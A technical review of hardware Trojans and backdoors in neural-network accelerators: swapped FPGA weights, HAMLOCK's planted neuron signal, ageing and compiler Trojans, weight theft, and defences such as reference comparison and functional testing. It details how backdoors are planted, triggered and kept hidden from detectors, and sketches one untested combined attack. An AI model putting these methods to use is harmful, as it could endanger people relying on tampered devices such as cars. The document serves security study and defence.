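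The network classified marked stop signs as right-of-way signs 78.15% of the time. More replacements raised the success rate only slightly, and it levelled off at about 83% after 40. The paper's abstract calls the manipulation reliable, which somewhat overstates a 78.15% success rate.

A car sees the same sign many times as it approaches, which could help the adversary. If each picture had an independent 78% chance of being misread and the car went with the majority reading from five pictures, it would be wrong about 93% of the time. Successive pictures of one sign are not independent, though, so the true figure could be lower. The test also used a fixed set of images with the pattern added, so it gives little evidence of how well a sticker would work in rain or at an angle.

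The experiment is convincing about the swap but less so about how the replacement weights would be loaded. The researchers used an FPGA and delivered the weights in a new configuration file, rather than building a separate way to program the Trojan. On an ordinary chip, the adversary would have to add such a mechanism before manufacture and keep it hidden. Warnecke and colleagues point out that someone who can alter an FPGA's configuration file could insert the whole Trojan after deployment, without tampering with the supply chain.

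### Why checking the model file reveals nothing

The altered weights exist only inside the accelerator, so neither checking the model file's fingerprint nor searching the file for a backdoor will reveal them. Measuring accuracy on the finished device does not reveal them either. In the traffic-sign test, rounding alone lowered accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, and the versions with a backdoor stayed at around 94%.

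Suppose a car runs a stop sign and an investigator recovers the camera image and the model file. When the investigator runs the model on that image using an ordinary computer, it correctly outputs "stop". The investigator might reasonably suspect the camera, the brakes or a temporary fault before suspecting the chip.

If a model gives different answers on two chips, one of the chips may contain a Trojan, but it is also possible that someone altered only the model. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, produced such differences on ordinary graphics processors by changing the model alone. Processors round and add numbers in slightly different ways, which normally doesn't change the answer. The researchers shaped the network so that a chosen input lay almost exactly on the border between two answers, then adjusted the network until the rounding and addition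 differences led one processor to give one answer and another processor to give the other. This attack needs access to the model but no Trojan in the chip. Someone who finds that a model fails on only one kind of hardware should examine the model as well as the circuit.

### The cost of reaching a deployed device

The adversary can alter the design once and affect every chip made from it. The Xilinx accelerator's code is available only in encrypted form, but Warnecke and colleagues consider an outsider capable of altering it because the encryption standard has known weaknesses. The adversary may also need to obtain the network only once, since every car of the same model probably runs the same one. But the replacement weights have to reach each target.

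Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this during a routine inspection at a workshop, by breaking into the car, through remote access, or by infiltrating the company that deploys the network. The last of these could take the least effort per victim. An insider could copy the network without extracting it from a car, and might be able to send the replacement weights to many cars in an ordinary software update instead of breaking into them one at a time.

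An adversary with that much access to a car could presumably also tamper with its other software, so the Trojan is useful only in some situations, for example if the owner checks the software carefully but trusts the chip, or if the adversary wants the failure to look like an ordinary error by the network. The Trojan also lets the adversary decide later whom to harm. The adversary could put the dormant Trojan in every car of a fleet, then load the backdoor into only one.

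Software updates may force the adversary to come back. The researchers retrained their networks slightly and found that the backdoor still worked well in the updated versions. However, they designed the Trojan to act on the original network alone, and only suggest that a looser match could handle updates. The version they built identifies the weights by their memory address. An update that moved the weights could therefore disable the Trojan, and a different network at the same addresses might accidentally receive the replacement weights and make unexplained errors.

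### A signal in the model and a Trojan in the chip

*HAMLOCK* assumes that the chip's manufacturer also handles the network before deployment, so the attack doesn't require a visit to the device. The manufacturer changes up to three neurons so that they respond unusually strongly to a pattern. One part of the Trojan monitors those neurons, and another adds a large amount to the score of the adversary's chosen answer. The changes to the neurons don't produce that answer by themselves, so the network still classifies images with the pattern correctly on a chip without the Trojan.

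As a simplified example of the signal, suppose the pattern covers four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The adversary gives a neuron weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 for these pixels and a bias of −1.5. All other pixels get a weight of zero, so the rest of the image has no effect. If the four pixels are white, black, white and black, the total is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5. If they are all the same shade, the weighted inputs cancel and the total is −1.5, so the neuron outputs zero. The chip only has to check whether the activation is above zero.

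An ordinary model backdoor does not provide such a clear signal. When the researchers planted one by adding examples to the training data, no single neuron cleanly separated marked images from unmarked ones. A Trojan would have needed a larger circuit to combine many activations. In HAMLOCK, the network combines them, so the circuit can stay small.

#### Results on four sets of images

The tests covered handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The pattern was a three-by-three-pixel square, which covers about 0.9% of a traffic-sign image and 0.02% of an ImageNet photograph. The researchers used two network designs for each set except MNIST, which had one. The table gives the range of success rates across designs and the largest fall in accuracy on unmarked images.

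| Images | Success with one neuron | Success with three neurons | Largest fall in accuracy, one neuron | Largest fall in accuracy, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points | None |
| GTSRB | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 1.7 points | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |

*HAMLOCK* gives the fall in accuracy on ImageNet as at most 2.6%, which is correct for the single-neuron version, but the three-neuron version loses slightly more. A customer might well accept a loss of this size. Warnecke and colleagues lost about as much accuracy from rounding alone.

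The single-neuron version changes a neuron in the first layer, which receives the pixels of the pattern directly. A careful defender could inspect that layer one neuron at a time, so another version spreads the signal over three neurons in three randomly chosen layers, and the Trojan acts only when all three respond strongly. This makes the signal harder to find but less reliable, because deeper neurons respond to mixtures of features and not to the pattern alone.

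The researchers used 100 clean images to choose and adjust those neurons. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with five images and up to 98% of the time with 500. It still succeeded more than 90% of the time when the images all came from a single class, so the choice of images seems to matter less than their number. Using more neurons also raised the success rate, from 74% with a single deeper neuron to 97.7% with nine in the same network, but accuracy on unmarked images fell from 92.3% to 89.3%.

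The 100 images came from the training data, although the threat model assumes the adversary has only a handful of clean inputs. The results might be somewhat worse if the manufacturer had to collect its own images. In the single-neuron version, the adversary does not need the 100 images to find the neuron, but still needs a few clean images to see how large the network's scores normally get, so that the payload can exceed them.

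#### What the altered network gives away

Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two tools for detecting tampered networks, never flagged HAMLOCK's networks. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that causes a wrong answer, but HAMLOCK's trigger causes one only when the network runs on the tampered chip. Both tools also missed DFBA, an older backdoor entirely in the weights, so these results are only weak evidence that involving the chip helps an attack evade detection.

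Two other tools, IBD-PSC and TED, provide a better comparison. They try to separate marked images from clean ones by examining how the network processes them. On a common scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.89 and 1 against DFBA but only about 0.5 against HAMLOCK, presumably because the network classified both the marked and the clean images correctly.

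Marked images get wrong answers once the network runs on the altered chip. The researchers tested this case with two detection tools that need only the network's inputs and outputs. Both did little better than guessing, but they were also largely ineffective against DFBA. The evidence that HAMLOCK can evade an inspection of the model is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can evade a thorough test of the finished device.

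Retraining the network did not remove the signal. The single-neuron version still succeeded every time, even when the defender retrained with marked images from the actual attack. The network already classified those images correctly, so the retraining had no error to fix. The three-neuron version weakened slightly but still succeeded about 90% of the time or more after most treatments.

#### Limits of the demonstration

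The researchers designed HAMLOCK for specialised chips in small devices and excluded general-purpose processors such as graphics cards. A chip dedicated to one network suits the attack best, because each neuron has a fixed place in the circuit. On an accelerator that runs many networks, the adversary would also have to control the software that assigns neurons to parts of the chip, so that the altered ones run on the part containing the Trojan. *HAMLOCK* claims that this takes minimal effort, but reports no experiment that tests it.

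The attack can also fire by accident if an ordinary image contains something very similar to the pattern. The researchers consider this unlikely if the pattern is well chosen. A plain square would be riskier than an unusual mix of colours.

The hardware results come from design software, which estimated the Trojan's area and power consumption for a 45-nanometre process. *HAMLOCK* reports no test on a board or a manufactured chip. The 0.01% overhead given in its abstract is a best case. For the smallest of the three accelerator designs, the three-neuron Trojan added 0.10% to the area and 3.39% to the power consumption. The researchers did not run the usual hardware tests for Trojans, which they considered impractical against such a small circuit.

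*HAMLOCK* also does not report whether the perfect success rate holds at lower numerical precision. The networks used 32-bit numbers, while small devices often round weights and activations to 8 bits to save energy. Rounding noticeably weakened the backdoor that Warnecke and colleagues built, but it might do less harm to a signal that is far above its threshold.

All the tests used image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of the paper, said in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that he expects monitoring activations to work for language models too, although the payload could differ. This is still a prediction, and his group is working on it.

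### Triggering the attack without changing the image

Researchers have considered altering both the network and the chip since the earliest work on Trojans in neural network hardware. In May 2018, shortly before Clements and Lao released their paper, *Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) described an adversary who supplies both the accelerator and the software for preparing networks. This adversary has more control over the network than HAMLOCK's adversary because they can interfere with the network's training.

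The attacker first trains a small part of the network to give the wrong answers they want, then freezes that part and trains the remaining weights until the whole network works normally. The Trojan's payload makes the chip ignore the remaining weights, so only the malicious part contributes to the answer.

Li and colleagues made a network confuse aeroplanes with cars in 92.6% of cases while the Trojan was active. With the Trojan inactive, the network was 91.78% accurate, compared with 91.79% for the original. When they chose the malicious part differently, to suit another accelerator design, the attack succeeded only 70.4% of the time. In a test on photographs of faces, the attack swapped two people every time.

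This attack does not require a marked image, which helps an adversary who cannot control what the camera sees. But the chip still needs another trigger. *HAMLOCK* objects that Hu-Fu often relies on a physical wire, which requires access to the device during the attack. The objection is fair for the simplest version, in which the trigger is a signal on one of the chip's pins. Li and colleagues also list triggers based on sensors or on a series of events, which might not require anyone to touch the device.

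### One point of access or two

The table compares the hard-wired case with the two main attacks that need a second point of access.

| Part | Clements and Lao | Warnecke and colleagues | *HAMLOCK* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong answer for one prepared image | A chosen wrong answer for any stop sign that carries the pattern | A chosen wrong answer for any image that carries the pattern |
| Position | Design house or foundry of a chip with hard-wired weights | Anyone who can change the accelerator's design before or during manufacture, and later someone who can reach the device | Design house or foundry that also handles the network, or someone who controls the tools that configure an FPGA |
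| Knowledge of the model | Architecture and every weight, from the design files | None before manufacture, then the whole network | Architecture and every weight, with permission or opportunity to change them |
| Knowledge of the data | No training or test images | No training images, but 30 photographs of stop signs | A few clean images, or about 100 for the three-neuron version |
| Knowledge of the circuit | Where each activation in the chosen layer appears | The accelerator's design and how its software arranges the weights | Where the chip computes the altered neurons and the final scores |
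| Later access | A way to submit the prepared image unchanged | A way to obtain the network, program each target and show it the pattern | A way to show the pattern to the device |

Both newer attacks can affect images that the adversary has never seen. Someone can put the pattern on a sign or a jacket without predicting the background or lighting, although neither team tested how well it works when captured by a real camera. Clements and Lao's adversary has to prepare a Trojan for each image, but their attack changes no weights, so it avoids the small, constant differences that altered weights cause in the other two attacks.

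The attack by Warnecke and colleagues gives the adversary the most freedom after manufacture. The adversary can choose the victim, the pattern and the wrong answer years later, for a network that did not exist when the factory made the chip. HAMLOCK's adversary has to choose the pattern and the target answer in advance. The circuit could delay the attack, for example by counting how many images the device has processed, and HAMLOCK also shows that it can require two patterns at once. But every device with the Trojan responds to the same pattern, so a single discovery could expose all of them.

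A second point of access makes an attack harder if the adversary has to obtain it separately. For example, if an adversary has a one in ten chance of altering an accelerator without being caught and an independent one in ten chance of reaching a particular car later, the whole attack has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding. But a manufacturer that receives the customer's network as part of an ordinary order already has both kinds of access that HAMLOCK needs. If the adversary instead uploads an altered network to a public repository, the attack also depends on the victim choosing that network and sending it to the right manufacturer.

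HAMLOCK needs access to both the weights and the circuit. In a hard-wired chip, both are in the same design files, so one point of access is enough. Clements and Lao did not test changes to the weights, but HAMLOCK suggests that such changes would be very useful to an adversary, since changing one neuron could extend the attack from a single prepared image to any image with the pattern. A threat model for a hard-wired chip should therefore state whether the adversary can change the weights or only read them. If the adversary can change them, limiting the goal to one image is too optimistic.

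## Attacks that do not need the weights

An adversary who knows a chip's circuit but not the network it runs can still lower that network's accuracy, because every answer depends on the same multipliers and output stage. To do more precise harm, the adversary usually needs a substitute for the weights, such as a working chip to experiment on.

### Making the chip wear out early

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a foundry or IP core vendor that makes a chip's multipliers age too fast. Transistors slow down with use, and the type this attack exploits wears mostly while its input is 0.

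A multiplier contains many full adders, small circuits that each add three bits. The order of the bits doesn't affect the sum, so an adversary can swap the wires that carry them without changing any result. For example, if the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, swapping the last two gives 1, 0 and 1, which still add up to 2. But a transistor that used to receive a 1 now receives a 0 and starts to wear. If it lies on the multiplier's slowest path, the multiplier slows down. Eventually some products arrive after the end of the clock cycle, and the chip uses a wrong number.

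To choose the swaps, the adversary simulates all six input orders for each adder on the slowest paths and keeps the most damaging one. The adversary needs the circuit and a rough estimate of how often each input bit is 0, but no information about the network.

In simulations, rewiring every adder on the slowest path of an 8-bit multiplier added 29% to its delay after four years, on top of natural ageing, and 48% in a second multiplier design. Manufacturers leave a safety margin for ageing, which Heidary and Joardar assumed covers four years of normal wear, so accuracy barely changed at first and then fell steadily. After four years, the average loss was 51 percentage points for image networks, 26 for a network that classifies chemical compounds and 14 for a language model. The worst loss was 64 points. The language model's loss may look milder than it is because the model chose between only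 two answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

The adversary can limit the number of swaps to make them harder to find, but this reduces the damage. Rewiring every adder in the 8-bit multiplier put 16% of all possible input pairs at risk of a wrong product after four years, compared with 3% when only the slowest path was rewired. Even so, one image network lost 40 points from the smaller change, compared with 55 from the larger one.

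These four-year figures are predictions from a formula for transistor ageing, applied to a model of a 22-nanometre process. Nobody has aged a real chip this way. The attack is plausible because a new chip would pass every functional test, but the adversary cannot choose the image, the wrong answer or exactly when errors begin. The attack also fits the usual idea of a hardware Trojan only loosely, since the adversary adds no gates and the trigger is wear.

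### Errors on a schedule

The adversary in *FINN-Tro* controls when the errors begin and, with one of the payloads, which answer the chip gives. The target is FINN, an open-source model compiler for FPGAs that gives each layer its own hardware. The adversary alters the compiler to add a Trojan when it writes the code for the last layer. The Trojan collects the scores for all possible answers, changes some of them, and passes them to the circuit that picks the highest.

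The Trojan's trigger counts images. In periodic mode, the Trojan acts on every $N$th image. In persistent mode, it acts on the $N$th image and every image after that. One payload adds a fixed amount to one answer's score, another subtracts it, and a third swaps the scores of two answers. The researchers set $N$ to 5 and the amount to 255, then ran two networks on a PYNQ-Z1 board.

| Payload and trigger | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on colour photographs |
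|---|---|---|
| No Trojan | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Addition, periodic | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Addition, persistent | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap, periodic | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap, persistent | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Subtraction, periodic | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Subtraction, persistent | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Simple arithmetic predicts most of these results. With periodic addition, the chip gives the same forced answer to every fifth image, and that answer is right about a tenth of the time. For the digit network, the expected accuracy is

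$$0.8 \times 92.96\% + 0.2 \times 10\% \approx 76.4\%$$

The measured loss was 76.20%. Almost any network with ten possible answers and similar accuracy would have about the same loss, whatever its weights. The adversary only has to pick an amount large enough to outweigh ordinary scores, and the circuit's number format helps determine how large that is.

FINN's built-in check misses the Trojan because it tests a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. A customer who ran a few hundred labelled images on the finished board would notice accuracy falling from 93% to 76% or 10%. *FINN-Tro* suggests that an adversary could use a larger $N$ or a smaller amount. At 30 images a second, a 30-bit counter would take more than 13 months to fill. But an ordinary counter loses its count when the power goes off, so this delay would work only in a device that runs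 continuously.

The Trojan is also fairly large. It increased the number of logic blocks by up to 6.7% in the digit network's circuit and 2.5% in the larger photograph network's, far more than Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan did.

In the paper's threat model, the adversary has neither the trained network nor the training data. But the FINN compiler takes the trained network as its input, so a tampered public copy could use a customer's weights to calculate a precise payload and build it into the circuit, even if the attacker never sees those weights.

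### Making one class fail

In Xu and colleagues' attack, a foundry makes a chip fail on one class of inputs, such as photographs of a particular person, while it handles most others normally. The chip is protected by logic locking, and the foundry causes the failure by activating it with a wrong key. The foundry does this to chips it makes beyond the owner's order, then sells them on the grey market. The attack harms the people who buy these extra chips, while the owner's chips work correctly.

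The attack exploits a trade-off in how designers lock chips. If a wrong key caused errors everywhere, an attacker could use those errors to eliminate wrong keys quickly. Many locking schemes therefore make each wrong key corrupt only a few values. In two well-known schemes, a wrong $k$-bit key corrupts only one input in $2^k$. In the type of locking that Xu and colleagues simulated, the corrupted values lie close together, and the key determines their location.

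Suppose a locked neuron usually has an activation near 0.9 for photographs of one person and below 0.5 for everyone else. The foundry looks for a key that corrupts values near 0.9. The neuron then works normally for most people but produces a large error for that person. In the researchers' notation, the neuron's output is

$$x = g\!\left(f\!\left(\sum_j w_j x_j + b\right);\, k\right)$$

where $f$ is the neuron's usual function and $g$ is the locking circuit, which changes nothing if the key $k$ is correct. The foundry keeps the weights $w_j$ and the bias $b$ fixed and adjusts only $k$.

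Xu and colleagues locked one randomly chosen neuron in each of three networks and attacked two classes in each. In the largest network, accuracy on the attacked class fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the other classes. In the smallest network, the attacks affected other classes more. Attacking the digit 1 lowered accuracy on it by 37.4 points, but also lowered accuracy on the digit 9 by 22.

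The foundry had almost no control over which wrong answer the chip gave. When the researchers tried to make the chip choose a particular class, the chance of that answer rose by an average of only 1.15 percentage points, and in one of the four cases it fell slightly. The key determines when the error occurs but not how large it is, so the foundry cannot adjust the error to favour a particular answer.

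These accuracy losses are also easier to notice than they first appear. If ten classes are equally common, losing 74 percentage points on one class and 1.7 on each of the others lowers overall accuracy by about 9 points. A buyer with labelled test images could detect this drop, although someone buying on the grey market might not know what accuracy to expect.

The search for a key normally requires the weights, and it is doubtful that the foundry can do without them. Xu and colleagues argue that the foundry can instead watch each neuron's inputs and outputs through the test circuitry of a working chip. But anyone with that much access could come close to working out the weights. If the foundry sets one of a neuron's inputs to 1 and the rest to 0, the neuron's total is that input's weight plus the bias. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments in software with the complete networks available,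 so the results do not settle the question. The foundry would also need example images of the class it wants to attack, but it could probably collect these itself.

The foundry built the circuit exactly as designed and then gave it the wrong key, so it hasn't inserted a hardware Trojan in the strict sense. Comparing the chip with a clean layout would show no difference.

### A Trojan that leaks the weights

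Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, designed a Trojan that steals the weights. Its target is a type of experimental accelerator that stores weights in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and does arithmetic with electric current. Each memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, the ease with which current flows through it. If the inputs are voltages $V_i$ and the conductances are $G_i$, the current that reaches a neuron is

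$$I = \sum_i G_i V_i$$

A converter then turns this current into a train of electrical pulses. A larger current produces more frequent pulses, which show up in the chip's power consumption.

An attacker who owns such a chip could submit an image with a single active pixel, so that only one cell feeds each neuron. All the neurons would still draw power at once, so the Trojan diverts current away from every converter except one. The attacker then measures the chip's power consumption and compares it with a library of reference measurements to determine one weight. Pixel patterns in the input image switch the Trojan on and off and select the next converter.

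Whoever inserts the Trojan needs to know the circuit and roughly how the network is laid out, but not the weights. Someone else can take the measurements later. A dishonest engineer could publish the patterns and let anyone who buys the chip extract its network.

In simulation, the attack recovered more than 90% of the weights of a small digit-reading network with about 41,000 weights. With one kind of memory cell, it recovered only 64.1%, but giving the converters two more bits of resolution raised this to 97.1%. The remaining weights produced too little current to register. With 5-bit converters, the copies' accuracy was still within 2.65 percentage points of the original's. Converters with only four or eight levels would block most of the theft, but would also limit what the accelerator could do.

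The trigger looks less convincing. Wu and colleagues report that patterns of 50 to 75 bits set it off by accident about once in 1,000 random test images. Fifty independent random bits would match a given pattern about once in $10^{15}$ tries, so the pixels were probably far from independent. Since the same pattern switches the Trojan on and off, an accidental firing could leave a neuron disabled until the pattern appeared again. A busy device might start making unexplained errors within hours. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey, also notes that the evidence comes from simulation, not a manufactured chip.

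### Recovering the weights without a Trojan

An adversary may not need a Trojan to steal a network, because the network's answers alone can reveal its weights. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) searched for inputs at the boundary where the answer switches from one label to another. This boundary bends wherever a neuron turns on or off, and an attacker who finds enough of these bends can recover the neuron's weights. Their copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. The networks were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the attacker knew the architecture and could submit any numbers as input. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same researchers had found that as networks get deeper, it becomes exponentially harder to observe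 rarely switching neurons turn on or off.

An attacker can also try to recover weights from a chip's physical emissions. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes doing this with the electromagnetic signals of a small graphics processor. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to the specialised units that now do most neural network arithmetic on such processors, using a two-layer network. It also points out that fine-tuning a public model with a low-rank adapter leaves far fewer secret numbers to recover. Stealing a complete network is still difficult. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from a small device. In their noise-free simulations, 5,000 measurements were enough to copy an eight-layer network's accuracy, but 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network.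 With realistic noise, more than 12 million measurements recovered only 34% of one network's first-layer weights exactly and under 2% of its second-layer weights. They tested networks that use floating-point numbers, and suggest that networks with integer arithmetic, which are common in small accelerators, might be easier to copy.

If these methods work on a particular device, they give a black-box adversary white-box access, but usually too late to improve a Trojan already fixed in the silicon. The stolen weights would be more useful for programming a Trojan like the one Warnecke and colleagues built, or for altering the next batch of chips.

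### Which goals require the weights

The table gives the six-part statement for each attack. The knowledge entries list what the attacker needs to know, which may be less than the adversary knows.

| Part | Early ageing | *FINN-Tro* | Wrong key | Weight-leaking Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower accuracy after some years | Lower accuracy, or one forced answer, on a schedule | Wrong answers for most inputs of one class | A usable copy of the weights |
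| Position | Foundry or IP core vendor | Anyone who controls the compiler | Foundry that sells extra chips | Core vendor, design team or foundry, perhaps with a partner |
| Knowledge of the model | None | None, though the compiler receives the whole network | Architecture, and either the weights or detailed measurements from a working chip | Architecture |
| Knowledge of the data | None beyond a guess at how often input bits are 0 | None | Example images, including some of the attacked class | None |
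| Knowledge of the circuit | The multipliers and their slowest paths | How the compiler builds the last layer | The locked netlist and the locking method | The converters and the wires that carry the input |
| Later access | None | None | A way to activate the chips and have the model loaded | A device, the trigger patterns and equipment to measure power |

An adversary can lower a network's accuracy, force a fixed answer on a schedule, or steal the network without knowing its weights beforehand. Making the network fail on one class requires the weights or very detailed measurements. Clements and Lao's method for changing a few activations inside the network requires the weights themselves.

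An adversary could force a chosen answer for a chosen image without the weights by combining Wu and colleagues' trigger with *FINN-Tro*'s payload. The trigger recognises pixels before the network processes them, and the payload changes the scores after the network has finished. The combined Trojan would detect a particular pattern of pixels and then add a large amount to one answer's score. The adversary would only need to know which wires carry the input, which score belongs to which answer, and how large the scores can get.

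None of these researchers built that combination, and it has limits. Like Clements and Lao's trigger, a trigger that compares raw pixels suits digital files better than camera images. On a programmable accelerator, the Trojan might also be unable to identify the last layer. An adversary who knows the weights can use the network's own ability to recognise patterns, as HAMLOCK does, or hide the change in an earlier layer where a defender may be less likely to look. But keeping the weights secret does not rule out a targeted attack on a chip dedicated to one network that processes digital files.

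## What limits the adversary and which checks apply

An adversary who can read a chip's hard-wired weights can calculate how the network will respond to any given input. But before manufacture, the adversary has to guess which inputs the chip will receive, how other software will process them first, and how the owner will test the finished chip.

### What the weights leave out

Without the training or test data, the adversary can't measure how often the trigger will fire by accident. The weights determine which images would set it off, but how often such images turn up depends on where the device is used.

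The adversary also can't correct the circuit after manufacture. If a design-house engineer misjudges how one layer rounds its numbers, the trigger may never fire, leaving every chip with a useless Trojan that an inspector could still find. The same could happen if the owner retrains the network shortly before production and the engineer doesn't recalculate the payload in time. The programmable Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built avoids this problem, but the adversary needs access to the device later.

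Knowing the weights also doesn't help the adversary get a trigger input through a camera intact. Suppose a trigger checks eight activations, and each has a 90% chance of staying within the accepted range when the distance and lighting change. If the activations vary independently, all eight stay in range only 43% of the time. With 20 activations, this falls to 12%.

Other software usually prepares an image before the chip receives it, for example by cropping it or adjusting its brightness. This step is hard for the adversary to predict because the software isn't in the chip's design files and the operator can change it years later. Adapters are just as hard to predict. A defender could make prediction harder still by shifting each image a pixel or two at random. For programmable accelerators, Warnecke and colleagues suggest changing the order in which the chip receives its weights, so that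 their Trojan can't find the ones it should replace. Nobody can reorder hard-wired weights, so changing the input is the closest equivalent. Random shifts might stop a trigger that needs an exact match, but probably not one that tolerates small movements.

Finally, the Trojan has to fit into the chip. The gaps between logic circuits hold filler cells that compute nothing. An adversary can replace these with new gates, but they may be far from the activations the trigger needs. Attaching a wire to a signal also slows that signal slightly, even while the Trojan is dormant. At a clock speed of 100 MHz, each step has 10 nanoseconds to finish. If the slowest path in a layer already takes 9.9 nanoseconds, a payload on that path can add only 0.1 before the chip risks errors on ordinary inputs. The layout shows how much room a Trojan has, which can't be determined from the weights. An adversary who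 can change only the metal layers that hold the weights, as in Taalas's HC1, can't add any transistors.

### What the defender can compare the chip with

Many checks need a golden reference, and whether one exists depends on where the adversary sits.

| Adversary | Clean reference | How the defender can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry, or someone who intercepts the files on their way there | The designer's final layout | Photograph finished chips and compare them with it |
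| Outside design house | The code or netlist that the owner sent | Check that the returned layout matches it and contains nothing extra |
| IP core vendor | None for the core | Search the core's code for suspicious structures |
| The chip's own designer | For a buyer, at most the trained model | Compare the chip's answers with the model's |
| Maker of the model compiler | The trained model | Compare answers, or compile the model again with another tool |

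Warnecke and colleagues point out that if the designer or a supplier is the attacker, no Trojan-free version of the circuit exists for comparison. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification, doesn't help either, because the dishonest company would carry it out.

Their argument concerns a programmable accelerator. In a hard-wired chip, the trained model specifies exactly what the circuit should compute. A buyer who has the model, including the chip's rounding rules, has a partial reference for checking the chip even if the designer is dishonest. A buyer who also has the netlist could try to prove that each layer performs the right arithmetic for every input, which would rule out even a rare trigger in those layers. This might be too much work for a network with billions of weights.

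Another finished chip is a good reference only if someone has established that it is clean. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip made from them contains the Trojan, so comparing them with each other won't expose it, but a thorough examination of one could. If someone swapped a few chips during distribution, sampling is much less reliable. When one chip in 100 is infected, a sample of ten chips to take apart has less than a 10% chance of including an infected one.

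#### Searching the design files

Buyers of third-party IP cores can look for structures that resemble known Trojans. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network, which learns from how a circuit's parts connect, to find such structures in hardware code from untrusted suppliers. On their own dataset, it found 92.30% of the Trojans, and 98.66% of its alarms were correct.

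The second figure would be much lower if Trojans were rare. If half the circuits in the dataset were infected, the tool would have raised a false alarm on about 1.3% of the clean ones. At that rate, if only one circuit in 1,000 were infected, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. The tool could still narrow down what an engineer has to read, but an alarm alone would be weak evidence against a supplier.

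Chip size is another obstacle to detection. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, call existing detection methods impractical for modern chips, which can have tens of billions of gates. They rewrite the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inversions, then learn a compact description of each gate's surroundings. The computation grows in proportion to the number of connections. On large benchmark designs, they report a clear separation between Trojan gates and ordinary ones.

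This kind of search might work well on a programmable accelerator, which repeats a few structures thousands of times, so an extra circuit attached to three neurons would look out of place. A Trojan could be harder to spot in a hard-wired chip if design software simplifies the multiplication for each weight differently, because that makes the chip less regular. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of methods that use AI to check hardware, uses AI accelerators as its motivating example.

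### Functional tests

If a proportion $p$ of inputs sets off the Trojan, the chance that $N$ independent tests will set it off at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If one input in a billion sets off the Trojan, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. A 95% chance takes about three billion tests. The small digit-reading network in *FINN-Tro* processed about 738,000 images a second, so it could run that many in a little over an hour. The photograph network processed about 2,000 a second and would need 17 days. But if the trigger depends on 64 random bits, even the faster network would need more than two million years for the same 95% chance.

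A trigger that tolerates variation is easier to find. Suppose it checks eight activations, each with 256 equally likely levels. If all eight must match exactly, one combination in $2^{64}$ sets off the trigger. If each can be up to 20 levels from its target, about one in 2.3 million does, and a million random tests have a 35% chance of finding the Trojan. These figures are illustrative, since real activations aren't random, but they suggest that an adversary who wants the trigger to work through a camera has to accept a greater risk of discovery.

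By the same formula, a trigger with a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 tests can fire on no more than about one in a million of the owner's images. To confirm a rate this low with 95% confidence, the adversary would need to try about three million similar images without an accidental firing. A foundry employee with no access to the owner's data is unlikely to have that many.

The value of $p$ also depends on which inputs the tester uses. If the trigger is a printed pattern on a jacket, a million photographs of people in ordinary clothes may never set it off. Random noise is unlikely to contain the pattern either. An owner who knows the weights could do better by searching for inputs that produce unusual activations, much as the adversary does when designing the attack.

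The formula doesn't apply to triggers that count inputs, because testing cannot succeed until the count is reached. But at the digit network's speed, a continuous test could reach even a count of a billion images in under half an hour.

#### Comparing answers while the chip is in use

Anyone testing a device before use has to guess the trigger, but a device in use may receive the real one. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same rounded model running in software. This doesn't require correct labels, because the hardware and software outputs should match even when the network is wrong.

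Repeating every calculation would defeat the purpose of the accelerator, but the owner could check a sample. If a device rechecks a random 5% of its images and the trigger appears in 20 images, it has a 64% chance of catching at least one wrong answer. A single use would have only a 5% chance of discovery, so sampling protects better against repeated fraud than against one attack on a car. Warnecke and colleagues add that a mismatch would not reveal the trigger or explain how the backdoor works.

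### Power and timing measurements

A Trojan's gates draw some power, and any gate it adds to a signal's path delays that signal. Testers can look for these effects without setting off the trigger. The effects can be hard to detect, though, because manufacturing variation also causes chips of the same design to differ in power use and delay.

*HAMLOCK* argues that its Trojan's overhead falls within this normal variation, but it cites earlier research rather than its own tests. The argument is much stronger for the paper's best-case power estimate of 0.01% than for the 3.39% it gives for the smallest accelerator.

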